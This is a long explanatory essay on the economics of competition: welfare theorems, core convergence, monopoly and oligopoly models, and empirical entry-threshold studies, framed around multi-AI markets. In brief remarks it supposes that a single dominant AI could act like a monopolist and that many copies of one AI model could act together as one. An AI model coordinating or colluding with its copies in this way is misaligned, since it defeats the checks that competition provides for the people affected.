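# Competition Among Many Optimizers as a Condition for Good Market Outcomes

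## What the first welfare theorem proves and where it needs price-taking

Economists have argued since the eighteenth century that people who trade only for their own benefit can bring about a result that is good for all of them. This idea is popularly known as the invisible hand, a phrase of Adam Smith's, and its modern mathematical form is the first welfare theorem. Under certain assumptions, a market in which supply equals demand leaves no gains from trade unused. One of those assumptions is that every buyer and seller treats prices as fixed. This describes a wheat farmer fairly well, since one farmer's whole harvest makes no visible difference to the price of wheat, but it doesn't describe a company that owns the only bridge into a town.

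Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, dates the theorem to Vilfredo Pareto in 1906 and calls crediting it to Adam Smith a "historical travesty". By competition Smith meant rivalry, with sellers fighting over customers and buyers bidding against each other. The idea of a seller too small to affect the price came later, from Augustin Cournot in 1838, and Blaug credits the word "price-taker" to Tibor Scitovsky. Two airlines on the same route may compete in Smith's sense by fighting over every passenger, but the theorem does not cover them because each knows that its own fares affect the market price.

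A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. If many AI systems of comparable power do much of the world's producing and bargaining, competition might keep each in check, and people might benefit even if no system aims at their welfare. If one system dominates, it might be in the position of the bridge owner. How far either comparison holds depends on what competition does in markets, and why.

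### A market as an optimizer

An optimizer is anything that steers outcomes toward a higher value of some measure, whether or not it wants anything. A firm that maximizes profit is an optimizer, and so is a market, which raises the total gain from trade. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 90 for a good that a seller can make for 20. A sale at any price in between creates a gain of 70, and the price determines how they split it. The sale raises the market's total gain even though each cares only about their own share. Once traders have made all such deals, the total can rise no further, and nobody has had to calculate it. *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, Autor's lecture notes for MIT students, describes the market as "solving" a maximization problem that a government agency would struggle with because the agency would lack the information.

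Traders need very little understanding for this to work. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. The market still achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade, partly because a program with a value of 90 drew its bids from a wider range than a program with a value of 25 and usually outbid it, so goods tended to go where they were worth most.

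Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the restriction against accepting losses is itself a requirement of rationality, since it makes traders look after their own interests. The objection is fair, and it narrows the result, because the traders need some self-interest, though perhaps only enough to refuse a bad deal. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, also reports that only some market outcomes are unaffected by how intelligent the traders are. And a program that bids at random cannot hold goods back to drive up the price, which is what worries economists about large traders.

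### The theorem and its proof

A price taker is a buyer or seller who treats market prices as given because its own trades hardly change them. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and trades at which every price taker does the best it can and supply equals demand. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

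In the second definition, everybody takes prices as given, which leaves open who sets them. *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975) adds a fictitious agent, the "impersonal market", which responds to any mismatch between supply and demand by choosing the prices that maximize the value of excess demand. At an equilibrium there is no excess demand. The theorem starts from such an equilibrium, so its proof doesn't depend on how the market got there.

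The proof starts with an economy in which people only exchange goods they already own. Each person's income is the value of the goods they own at the going prices, and in equilibrium each person buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Suppose some other division of the same goods would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who would be better off must be getting a bundle that costs more than their income. Otherwise they would have bought it already.
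2. Anyone who would be equally well off must be getting a bundle that costs at least their income. If it cost less, they could have bought it and spent the remaining money on a little more of something, and so ended up better off than they are. (This step assumes that people can always find some small change that they would like.)
3. Add up over everybody. The new bundles together cost more than total income.
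4. But total income is the value of all the goods there are, and the new division uses the same goods. The new bundles together cost exactly total income.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such division exists. With prices p, original holdings eᵢ and new bundles yᵢ, step 3 is Σ p·yᵢ > Σ p·eᵢ, while step 4 is Σ p·yᵢ = Σ p·eᵢ.

*The welfare theorems and the core of an economy* (Border, 2019) gives a slightly longer proof that includes firms. Each firm has chosen the production plan that earns the most profit at the going prices, so no other set of plans could raise the total value of the goods available. The supposedly better division again costs more than that total.

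Price-taking enters in the first two steps, and again in the condition on firms. The inference in step 1 from "she did not choose it" to "she could not afford it" is sound if she treats prices as fixed. But a very large buyer might pass up a bundle she could afford at today's prices because buying it would raise the price of everything else she buys. Similarly, a large seller might pass up a plan that would be more profitable at today's price because the extra output would lower that price. The inequalities can fail for such traders, in which case we can't add them up to complete the proof.

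### The same market with price takers and with a monopolist

A numerical example illustrates the failure. Buyers take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, so the most eager buyer values a unit at about 100, the buyer of the fortieth unit at 60, and the buyer of the eightieth at 20. Every unit costs 20 to make, so marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is always 20.

If sellers take the price as given, it settles at 20. Above 20 every seller would want to sell more, since each extra unit brings a profit, and below 20 nobody would sell. At 20, buyers want 80 units, which they value at anywhere from 100 down to 20 each. Their combined gain over the price they pay is the area of a triangle, ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. The sellers just cover their costs, so the total surplus, the whole gain from trade, is also 3,200.

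If one firm controls the entire supply and charges every buyer the same price, its profit on Q units is (100 − Q − 20) × Q, or 80Q − Q². This is largest at Q = 40, where the price is 60 and the profit is 1,600. The forty remaining buyers gain ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The other 800 of the original 3,200 is a deadweight loss, the surplus that units 41 to 80 would have produced if the firm had made them. Market power is the ability to profit by holding price away from the competitive level, as this firm does.

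The firm stops at forty units because it could sell a forty-first only by cutting the price to 59 for all its buyers. It would gain 39 on the new unit and lose 40 on the other forty. A price taker who could sell at 60 would gain 40 on the next unit and lose nothing on the others, so it would keep producing. The monopolist therefore turns down a plan that would earn more at the going price, which the proof rules out.

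The result is Pareto inefficient. Suppose the firm made one more unit and sold it privately for 40 to the person who values it at 59, without changing its other sales. The buyer would gain 19, the firm would gain 20, and nobody would lose. But the other buyers would soon ask for the same price.

### What large numbers have to do with it

The proof does not depend on the number of people in the economy, though popular accounts often suggest that it does. *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, a 2007 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists "very large numbers of buyers and sellers" among the theorem's assumptions. Autor teaches the theorem with just two people, who trade food for shelter, and assumes that neither holds goods back to get a better price. He admits that this assumption is a bit contrived with two people but defends it as realistic with many.

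Even a market with a single seller is efficient if that seller takes the price as given. Oskar Lange, an economist who in the 1930s wanted to run a socialist economy using prices, wrote that the managers of state industries obviously could influence prices, so the planning board would have to order them to treat prices as given. Under that order, the lone firm in the example would face a price of 20, make 80 units and create the full surplus of 3,200. It would earn nothing, though it could earn 1,600 by disobeying. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, think that Lange and others took the wrong lesson from the theory. The theory shows what happens if everyone takes prices as given, but it doesn't explain why anyone would.

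Their own explanation compares what a trader earns with what the trader adds to total surplus. Suppose many firms can make the good for 20 and one of them closes. The others make up its output at the same cost, and total surplus stays at 3,200. The closed firm had added nothing to the total and earned no profit, so its earnings matched its contribution. If there is only one firm and it closes, the whole 3,200 disappears. A lone firm that charges 20 therefore earns no profit while contributing 3,200, so it has reason to charge more. Makowski and Ostroy (1995), in *Appropriation and Efficiency*, build a revised first theorem on this comparison, for traders who can set prices and open new markets. In this version, efficiency requires that private rewards match social contributions and that traders do not fail to coordinate on which goods to produce.

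Large numbers matter, then, because they take away most of the reason to break the rule. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, worked out how much one consumer could gain by manipulating prices instead of honestly stating what it wants to buy. The gain is usually above zero, so honesty is usually not the very best strategy. As the number of consumers grows, however, the gain shrinks to zero, at least if the economy grows in certain regular ways, such as by adding exact copies of the consumers already in it. (An older approach, which Francis Edgeworth began in 1881, starts from bargaining and derives competitive prices without assuming price-taking at all.)

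Even with many sellers, price-taking requires the goods to be much alike, as Makowski and Ostroy point out, because a seller whose product has no close substitute keeps some control over its price. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Supply and demand* gives wheat, rice, coffee and tomatoes as examples of markets that come close to meeting both conditions.

### Efficient and good

Besides price-taking, the theorem requires that there be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the trade and are not included in the price. It also requires that everything people care about has a market, that buyers know what they are getting, and that property is secure enough that people obtain things by paying for them.

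Even if all of that holds, "efficient" is much weaker praise than "good". In Autor's extreme example, one person owns everything and the other owns nothing, and the outcome is already Pareto efficient because any change would make the owner worse off. On Blaug's reading, Pareto wanted a standard that would let economists judge outcomes without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Economists therefore cannot use such a standard to distinguish a fair division from an unfair one.

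Suppose the lone firm in the example market knows what each buyer would pay, charges each of them exactly that, and can stop them from reselling. It then has no reason to hold back output, because it can charge one buyer a low price without lowering the price for the rest. It makes all 80 units and keeps the entire surplus.

| | Units sold | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Deadweight loss |
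|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers take the price as given | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| One seller, one price for all | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One seller, a separate price for each buyer | 80 | from 100 down to 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

The first and third outcomes are both efficient. But in the third, buyers are no better off than if the good did not exist, so they would be right to prefer the ordinary monopoly even though it is inefficient.

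When competition replaces monopoly, buyers gain 2,400 but the firm loses 1,600. Everyone would come out ahead only if the buyers compensated the firm, for example by paying it 2,000. Economists who call the change an improvement without that payment are either relying on compensation that may never happen or judging whose gains matter more. The 3,200 also measures what people are willing to pay, which depends on what they have, so someone who badly needs the good but has no money adds nothing to it.

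The second welfare theorem shows that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if somebody first redistributes what people own. This is why many economists prefer to address fairness through transfers and leave prices alone. But the redistribution has to come from outside the market, from a government or some other body with the power and the will to carry it out.

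Efficiency in this sense also concerns the use of given resources and known techniques. Blaug argues that Smith admired commercial society for its growth. Growth can conflict with this kind of efficiency. When a government grants a patent, it deliberately creates a monopoly and accepts something like the second row of the table for some years, because a firm might never have developed the good without the prospect of the 1,600.

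## How bargaining among many traders leads to competitive prices

The first welfare theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth asked what would happen if nobody posted prices and people bargained instead. They could make deals in groups of any size and drop a provisional deal whenever they found a better one. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes his answer that the outcome is "indeterminate" without competition and "perfectly determinate" with perfect competition. By competition he meant only the number of people one could bargain with. He argued that as this number grows, bargainers end up close to the trades they would have made at competitive prices, even if none of them takes a price as given. He proved this for a simple case with two goods, and economists took about eighty years to prove it more generally.

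### Blocking and the core

An allocation is a list of who ends up with which goods. A group of traders blocks an allocation if they could all do better by trading only among themselves with the goods they brought. The core is the set of allocations that no group can block. Since all the traders together also count as a group, every allocation in the core is Pareto efficient. The definition does not involve prices. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, points out that the core makes sense even for two or three traders, whereas competitive equilibrium makes economic sense only if no trader can easily change the prices.

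For two traders the core can be very large. Suppose A owns one unit of good x, B owns one unit of good y, and both value a bundle at √(xy), so without trade each has a utility of zero. An efficient division gives A some share t of both goods and B the rest, which makes their utilities t and 1 − t. Neither can do better alone, so every t from 0 to 1 is in the core. At competitive prices the goods would exchange one for one, each trader would sell half of what they own, and t would be 0.5. But two people who bargain have no particular reason to choose that division.

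### Adding copies of the traders

A replica economy contains r copies of each original trader, with the same goods and the same tastes. In the core, copies of the same trader must end up equally well off. Edgeworth reasoned that if two A–B couples settle on different terms, the worse-treated A and the worse-treated B can "rush together, leaving their partners in the lurch". Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, gives the general argument, in which the worst-off trader of each type joins a group that gives each member the average of what their type receives. The group can do this because the averages add up to exactly what its members own, and traders who prefer mixtures to extremes like the average better than the worst. So a single number t still describes every core allocation in the example.

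Now suppose there are two A's and two B's, and somebody proposes t = 0.3, which would give each A a utility of 0.3 and each B 0.7. Two A's and one B can instead trade among themselves, with two units of x and one unit of y between them. If the B takes one unit of x and keeps half a unit of y, its utility is √0.5, or about 0.71. Each A keeps half a unit of x and receives a quarter of a unit of y, for a utility of about 0.35. All three are better off than under the proposal, and the other B has nobody to trade with.

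The proposal was vulnerable because it required each A to give 0.7 units of x for only 0.3 units of y. An A would rather trade less on such poor terms, while a B would gladly sell more. One A and one B cannot both get what they want, because whatever one buys the other sells. But if two A's trade with one B, each A can trade less than proposed while the B trades more in total. At t = 0.5, the terms are one for one and each side wants to trade exactly as much as it does, so this opportunity disappears.

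In general, a group of a A's and b B's owns a units of x and b units of y, and it can divide a total utility of √(ab) among its members however it likes. The proposal promises them at + b(1 − t). They can block it if √(ab) is larger. When the group has more A's than B's, this works out to

t < 1/(1 + √(a/b)).

The bound is highest when the two numbers are nearly equal, so the group that gives the highest bound contains all r of the A's and all but one of the B's. In the core, t must therefore be at least 1/(1 + √(r/(r−1))), and so must B's share, 1 − t.

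| Copies of each type | A's share in the core | Width of the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.0025 |

The core can only shrink as copies of the traders join the economy, because any group that could block an allocation before still can (Starr 2010), and the new traders make new groups possible.

### Where the price comes from

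Competitive allocations are in the core no matter how many traders there are, because the proof that they are efficient for the whole economy also applies to any group that trades only the goods it brought.

In 1963, Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the harder result, that only competitive allocations survive the bargaining, for any number of goods and any fixed number of types of trader. Border's version of their proof goes roughly as follows.

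1. Take an allocation that no group can block, however many copies there are. For each type, list every trade that would leave a trader of that type better off than the allocation does. A trade here means the amounts of each good that someone gives up and receives, starting from what they own.
2. Form all the weighted averages of the listed trades, mixing types freely. Suppose one of the averages came to zero, so that the amounts given up and received cancelled out for every good. Then some average close to it would have simple fractions as weights, say 3/7 of one type's trade and 4/7 of another's, and would leave a little of every good to spare. With enough copies in the economy, three traders of one type and four of the other could carry out these trades among themselves and share what is left over. They would block the allocation, which contradicts step 1. So no average comes to zero.
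3. A set of trades that contains all its own averages but does not contain zero must lie on one side of some flat surface through zero. The tilt of the surface assigns a price to each good. At these prices, any bundle that a trader would like better costs at least as much as the goods that the trader owns.
4. Each trader's bundle in the allocation costs exactly what the trader's own goods are worth, because no bundle can cost less than that and the totals must agree. So nobody could get a better bundle for less money.

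Step 3 shows only that a better bundle costs at least as much, but in a competitive equilibrium it must cost strictly more. Debreu and Scarf close this small gap by assuming that everyone starts with some of every good. The A's and B's do not satisfy this assumption, but the direct calculation gives the same result for them.

Traders do not need to know the prices in step 3, which a mathematician works out from the completed bargain. HET Website stresses that Edgeworth expected a large crowd of hard bargainers to reach the same outcome as price takers, but never thought competition turned people into price takers. The limit theorem therefore gives a reason to expect competitive outcomes without assuming price-taking, but it does not show whether somebody could profitably manipulate a market that does run on prices.

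### How fast a trader's influence shrinks

In the example, the width of the core is about 1/(4r), so doubling the number of traders halves the range left to bargain over. Lloyd Shapley constructed other replica economies whose cores shrink arbitrarily slowly, but he conjectured that they were rare. Debreu (2013), in *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy*, first published in 1975, proved his conjecture for smooth preferences. If the traders' initial holdings were picked at random, the probability of getting one of these slow cases would be zero, and in all other cases the core shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of traders.

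These results are about exact copies, but in his earlier lecture Debreu also reports a theorem of Birgit Grodal's for traders who may all differ. For economies close enough to a well-behaved one, the distance between the core and the competitive allocations is at most k divided by the number of traders. The constant k depends on the economy, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular market needs twenty traders or twenty thousand.

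Postlewaite and Roberts showed that a trader's gain from manipulating the price must vanish as the number of traders grows, and we can calculate that gain in the example. An honest A offers half a unit of x for sale, whatever the price. With two copies of each type, an A who offers 0.37 units raises the price of x by about 15 percent and her utility from 0.5 to 0.518. With ten copies, her best offer is 0.475 units, and she gains only 0.0006. The gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of traders, so it falls much faster than the core shrinks.

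If the economy grows other than by copying, Postlewaite and Roberts also require that equilibrium prices in the economy it is approaching change continuously as the economy changes. Otherwise, a small lie might move the market to a very different equilibrium, and a tiny trader could have a large effect. Koutsougeras and Ziros, in *Decentralization of the Core Through Nash Equilibrium*, connect the two lines of work by showing that core allocations in a large finite economy are approximately what results when each trader responds as well as possible to the others, so traders do not benefit from trying to manipulate the corresponding prices.

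A trader can also have influence through private information. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* describes a market where a few producers have private information that others can infer from the producers' actions, which gives each producer a reason to act misleadingly. Replicating the economy helps here too, because each producer's information adds less to what the others already reveal.

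### A market in which nobody matters

Aumann thought that all such results fit awkwardly with the idea of perfect competition. Economists call each trader's influence negligible, but with a finite number of traders it is never exactly zero. With a million copies of A and B, the core still has a width of about a quarter of a millionth.

Aumann represented the traders as the points on a line from 0 to 1. The size of a group is the length of line it occupies, so a single trader has size zero. Total supply is an integral over the line, so changing one trader's supply does not change the total. Aumann proved that in this model the core and the set of competitive allocations are exactly the same, which he noted is false for any finite number of traders.

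Aumann assumed that there are as many traders as points on a line. This is unrealistic, but he compared it to the way physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. The assumption let him drop several of Debreu and Scarf's. Their theorem requires many copies of every type of trader, which he considered far from economic reality, while in his model everyone can own and want different things. His proof keeps their main idea but replaces identical copies with groups of fairly similar traders. It does not show that the core contains any allocations, and without further assumptions both the core and the set of competitive allocations might be empty.

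### Large traders among small ones

Aumann excluded companies such as General Motors from his theorem. For markets that include them, he suggested a mixed model with a continuum of small traders and a few large ones, which mathematicians call atoms. Each atom makes up a positive share of the market and can join a group only as a whole.

Suppose one owner holds all of the x and a continuum of small B's hold the y. The owner can threaten to leave out a few B's and trade with the rest, which keeps the owner's share from falling below 0.5. The B's have no corresponding threat because they can achieve nothing without the owner, so the owner's share in the core can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The market is therefore not competitive, even though it has infinitely many traders. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved more generally that the bundle a small trader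 receives in the core is never worth more than the one they brought.

Monopoly causes no waste in the core, unlike in the standard account, because the group of all traders would block any wasteful outcome. A lone owner who posted a single price would do more harm. The B's spend half of their y on x at any price, so the owner would sell them almost no x in exchange for half of the y. The owner's utility would be nearly 0.71, and the B's utility would be close to zero. A bargain at t = 0.85 would be better for everyone.

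If the x is instead split between two owners with half a unit each, they might hope for t = 0.7, or 0.35 each, which leaves 0.3 for the B's as a whole. Either owner can abandon the other and trade with all the B's. That owner and the B's can reach a total utility of 0.71, so the owner could give the B's 0.32 and keep almost 0.39. The same kind of threat works against every t above 0.5. Shitovitz proved that if a market has two large traders of the same type, its core contains only competitive allocations. Joseph Greenberg and Benyamin Shitovitz later gave a short proof for two or more such traders in *A simple proof of the equivalence theorem for oligopolistic mixed markets*. They split the large traders into continuums of small ones, show that this leaves the core unchanged, and apply Aumann's theorem.

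The same happens in the market with demand P = 100 − Q. With one firm, the core includes every pattern of prices between the cost of 20 and the most each buyer would pay. If a second firm can also make any number of units at 20 each, the buyers can get the full surplus of 3,200 by dealing with either firm alone. Neither firm can then make a profit, so every unit sells for 20.

Two sellers may not be enough in practice. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* uses an example of two hotels to show what is odd about the theorem. A hotel with a hundred rooms charges $100 and one with three rooms charges $50. The small hotel could drop its guests and offer its rooms to three of the large hotel's guests for $70. The small hotel and its new guests would all be better off, so together they block the original arrangement. But the large hotel could take in the three people who lost their rooms, and it would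 have little reason to lower its price. The definition of the core does not account for what happens after a group has left.

According to the same source, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jean-François Mertens proved an even stronger theorem in 1971. One large trader has no power in the core if small traders of the same type exist alongside it, even if the small traders hold only 1 percent of the good. A real company with 99 percent of a market would not be nearly so constrained, so models in which sellers choose their own quantities (Cournot's) or prices (Bertrand's) are a better guide to how many sellers are enough for competitive prices.

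Both theorems also assume that the large traders act separately. Two owners who always act together count as one atom. M. Ali Khan's survey *Perfect Competition* emphasizes the assumption that agents are related only through the price system. Many copies of one AI model might not satisfy this assumption.

An atom can end up worse off than it would under competition, as Aumann showed with examples in *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973). When many small owners merge into one, groups that included only some of them can no longer form. The core grows because fewer groups can block allocations, and in Aumann's examples the added allocations are worse for the merged owner than the competitive outcome. Greenberg and Shitovitz replied in *Advantageous monopolies* (1977), which considers one large trader and a single type of small trader. In that setting, every core allocation is at least as good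 for the monopolist as some competitive one, provided that the small traders all receive the same bundle or all have the same preferences of a certain regular kind. The example with A and B meets the second condition, so its lone owner never gets less than 0.5. Aumann's examples therefore depend on less regular markets.

### What a group needs in order to leave

All of these results assume that traders can form groups without effort or expense. The groups that narrow the core are often very large. With ten traders of each type, the group that sets the lower limit of 0.487 contains nineteen of the twenty traders. If nobody could organize a group of more than three, the core would stay between 0.414 and 0.586 no matter how many traders arrived.

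Small costs also matter a great deal, because the gain from leaving is roughly the square of the distance from the competitive outcome. At t = 0.45, the best possible group gains only about 0.0025 per member. If joining a new group costs each member 0.005, which is 1 percent of their competitive utility, then every t between about 0.43 and 0.57 can survive, even in an infinitely large market. HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1974 called the work on infinitely many traders a "fanciful extension" but hoped that it might begin a longer effort to include the real barriers to forming groups. If money and prices are a device to simplify trading, as Aumann described them, the simplification may be worth a lot, because a seller who posts a lower price can attract customers without first negotiating with nineteen people.

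So far, the traders have only exchanged existing goods. When goods have to be produced, a group that leaves also needs the ability to make them. In *Core equivalence in coalition production economies*, Lopes and Turchick (2026) found that Volker Böhm's 1974 proof for this case can fail when returns to scale are decreasing. They also found that Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, in their 1971 proof, tacitly assumed that any individual could eventually carry out almost any production plan available to society as a whole. Lopes and Turchick repair the theorem without that assumption, and they allow a large group to produce more than its parts could separately. But their economy still grows by replication, which copies each trader's know-how, so the theorem cannot cover a market in which only one firm knows how to make the product.

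## How many sellers are enough for near-competitive prices

In the core, two identical firms are enough to bring the price down to cost, because buyers can leave one firm and strike a deal with the other. Most sellers decide how much to make or what to charge, and buyers respond, without this kind of bargaining. A market with a few sellers, each large enough to affect the others, is an oligopoly. The two standard models of oligopoly give different results for how many sellers are needed to bring prices close to competitive levels.

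### Firms that choose quantities

In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as fixed, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. In the running example, a single firm makes 40 units and charges 60. If two firms make 20 units each, the price is still 60, but either firm can profit by making one more unit. It would gain 39 on that unit and lose 20 on its existing sales, whereas a monopolist would lose 40. The other 20 of the loss falls on its rival, so both firms expand.

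A firm that makes q units stops expanding when its markup falls to q. With n identical firms, this means 80 − nq = q, so each firm makes 80/(n + 1) units and the price is 20 + 80/(n + 1). The deadweight loss is ½ × (80/(n + 1))², which is 1/(n + 1)² of the full surplus of 3,200.

| Firms | Price | Buyers' gain | Firms' total profit | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 25% |
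| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 11% |
| 3 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 6% |
| 4 | 36 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4% |
| 10 | 27.3 | 2,645 | 529 | 0.8% |

Whether ten firms are enough depends on whether we care about lost surplus or price. Ten firms waste less than 1 percent of the surplus, because the units they don't produce are worth only a little more than they would cost to make. But buyers still pay 36 percent more than cost, and it would take 39 firms to bring the price within 10 percent of cost.

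### Firms that choose prices

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that firms usually choose prices. Suppose two identical firms both charge 60 and earn 800 each. Either could charge 59, take all the customers and earn 1,599. The other firm then has the same reason to charge 58, and so on until the price reaches 20. On this account two firms are enough to bring the price down to 20, and a third would not lower it further.

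Bertrand's argument requires that a firm can serve the whole market as soon as it cuts its price. If each of two firms can make at most 25 units, and both sell all of them at a price of 50, a lower price would only attract customers they cannot serve. A higher price would reduce a firm's profit, provided that the buyers willing to pay the most get the cheaper firm's units. So the price stays at 50 even though the firms compete on price. David Kreps and José Scheinkman proved in 1983 that if firms first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price, the outcome is exactly Cournot's, under the same assumption about who gets the cheaper units. Cournot's model therefore suits industries where capacity takes years to build, while Bertrand's suits goods that any seller can supply in any amount at short notice.

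Differences between products also soften price competition, since some customers will stay with a product they prefer when it costs slightly more. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) gives an example in which production costs nothing and an extra unit of a rival's product lowers a firm's price by two-thirds as much as an extra unit of its own. A single owner of all the products would charge 50. Two, three and four separate firms would charge 25, about 17 and 12.5 if they chose prices, and 37.5, 30 and 25 if they chose quantities. Buyers would therefore pay the same price with four firms choosing quantities as with two choosing prices.

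### How repetition brings collusion back

Bertrand's firms undercut each other because each treats the current sale as its last. Firms that compete month after month may do better through tacit collusion, in which they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because each expects the others to do the same. In the simplest version, which game theorists call a grim trigger, every firm charges 60 as long as all the others do. If any firm undercuts, then from the next period on, they all charge 20 permanently.

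Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. In the example, n firms that share the monopoly profit earn 1,600/n each per period, which is worth

1,600/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1,600/n) / (1 − δ).

A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 1,600 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as profitable if (1,600/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,600, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. More firms make collusion harder because each firm's share of the profit is smaller, so it gains more by undercutting and loses less afterwards.

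The same calculation gives different thresholds for Cournot's firms. A firm that cheats gains less, because its extra output lowers the price, but the punishment is also milder, because firms still earn some profit under Cournot competition.

| Firms | Lowest δ, price competition | Highest interest rate per period, price competition | Lowest δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.53 |
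| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.75 |

These conditions are easy to meet. If firms can change prices every day and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, almost 4,000 price-setting firms could sustain the monopoly price under the formula. But the formula only shows when collusion is possible, not how likely it is. Collusion among thousands of firms is unlikely because one firm could cheat unnoticed, and because the firms would have to settle on a price without discussing it, even though the same threat supports every price between 20 and 60.

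It also assumes that the firms never know which period will be the last. If they did, they would all undercut in that period whatever had happened before, so the threat of punishment could not deter undercutting in the period before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the firms would undercut from the start. Experiments show that people don't reason this way.

### Doctors and tire dealers in small towns

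Theory thus allows anything from two sellers to thousands. Real markets are hard to study because firms rarely reveal their costs, but Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, found a method that requires neither costs nor prices. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 American towns, typically western county seats with a few thousand people. Each town was at least 20 miles from the next town of 1,000 people or more, so most residents had to buy locally. They took the counts from telephone books and trade listings, and visited some of the towns to check them.

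An entry threshold is the smallest market that can support a given number of firms. Suppose one dentist needs 800 people to cover the fixed costs of a practice. If a second dentist did not affect prices, 1,600 people would support both. If the second dentist drives prices down, each patient brings in less profit and the two need more than 1,600. Bresnahan and Reiss divided the number of people per firm that a town needs after gaining another firm by the number it needed before. If fixed costs are the same for every firm, a ratio of 1 means that the new firm leaves profit per customer unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it halves that profit.

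| | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Druggists | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Tire dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

A town had to be nearly four times as large to support two doctors as to support one. As more firms enter, the population needed per firm soon nearly stops rising, so most of the change in competition seems to come with the second or third firm. This surprised Bresnahan and Reiss, who had expected a more gradual change. These estimates leave out some variables that explained little, which hardly changes the results.

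Barbers and heating contractors showed a similar pattern, but a fourth car dealer needed a much larger market than the third. In these towns, the fourth was typically a second General Motors dealer, so it was the first to compete with another dealer for the same brand. Isolation also mattered. In a sample of counties that included less isolated towns, the ratio for the second doctor was only 1.05, presumably because a town's only doctor already competed with doctors in the next town.

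A ratio of 1 doesn't show that prices are competitive. The ratio would also be 1 if firms charged the monopoly price no matter how many there were, and the plumbers' ratios are consistent with either explanation. A lone plumber might also keep prices low for fear of attracting a second. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore telephoned tire dealers in 1990 to ask the price of a common radial tire. After adjusting for brand, mileage rating and local wages, tires cost about 8 percent less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices were similar in towns with one and two dealers, and also in towns with three, four and five. But in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 200 dealers, tires cost another 20 percent less.

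In *Entry*, a set of lecture slides for MIT students, Ellison concludes from the thresholds that all five trades seem to have reached the competitive limit by the fourth firm. Tire prices are evidence against this, because they level off at three dealers but well above the big-city price, so they must begin to fall again at some larger number of dealers. Ellison also points out that many of these towns were shrinking. A firm that has already paid its set-up costs may stay in a town that no new firm would enter, which makes the number of firms a weaker indicator of current profits.

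Grant, Kesternich and colleagues (2019), in *Market Size and Competition*, raise a more basic objection to comparing one ratio with the next. In Cournot's model with linear demand, the ratio rises from 1.125 for the second firm to 1.185 for the third, then falls to 1.171 for the fourth, even though the second firm reduces the markup more than any later one. The ratio reflects how much the firms' total profit falls, which in the running example is from 1,600 to 1,422 with the second firm and then to 1,200 with the third. The second firm cuts the markup by a third but also raises output by a third, and the extra sales make up for much of the loss. Grant and colleagues advise economists to draw conclusions from changes in the ratio only from the third firm onwards. They explain that nobody had noticed the problem because Bresnahan and Reiss had illustrated their method with a table for Cournot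 firms that listed whole-market ratios, which do decline steadily, under a heading for per-firm ratios.

This objection doesn't explain the ratios near 2, since Cournot's model with linear demand and constant marginal costs never gives a ratio above 1.2. Either the second doctor lowered prices by more than that model predicts, or later entrants had higher fixed costs. Bresnahan and Reiss found signs of higher fixed costs in every trade except plumbing, but they couldn't tell whether later entrants were less efficient or faced barriers to entry. Economists have since applied the method to other industries, including banks, hospitals, breweries, broadband providers, newspapers and funeral homes. According to Grant and colleagues, most of these studies also compare markets of different sizes, and only a few follow firms as they enter and leave.

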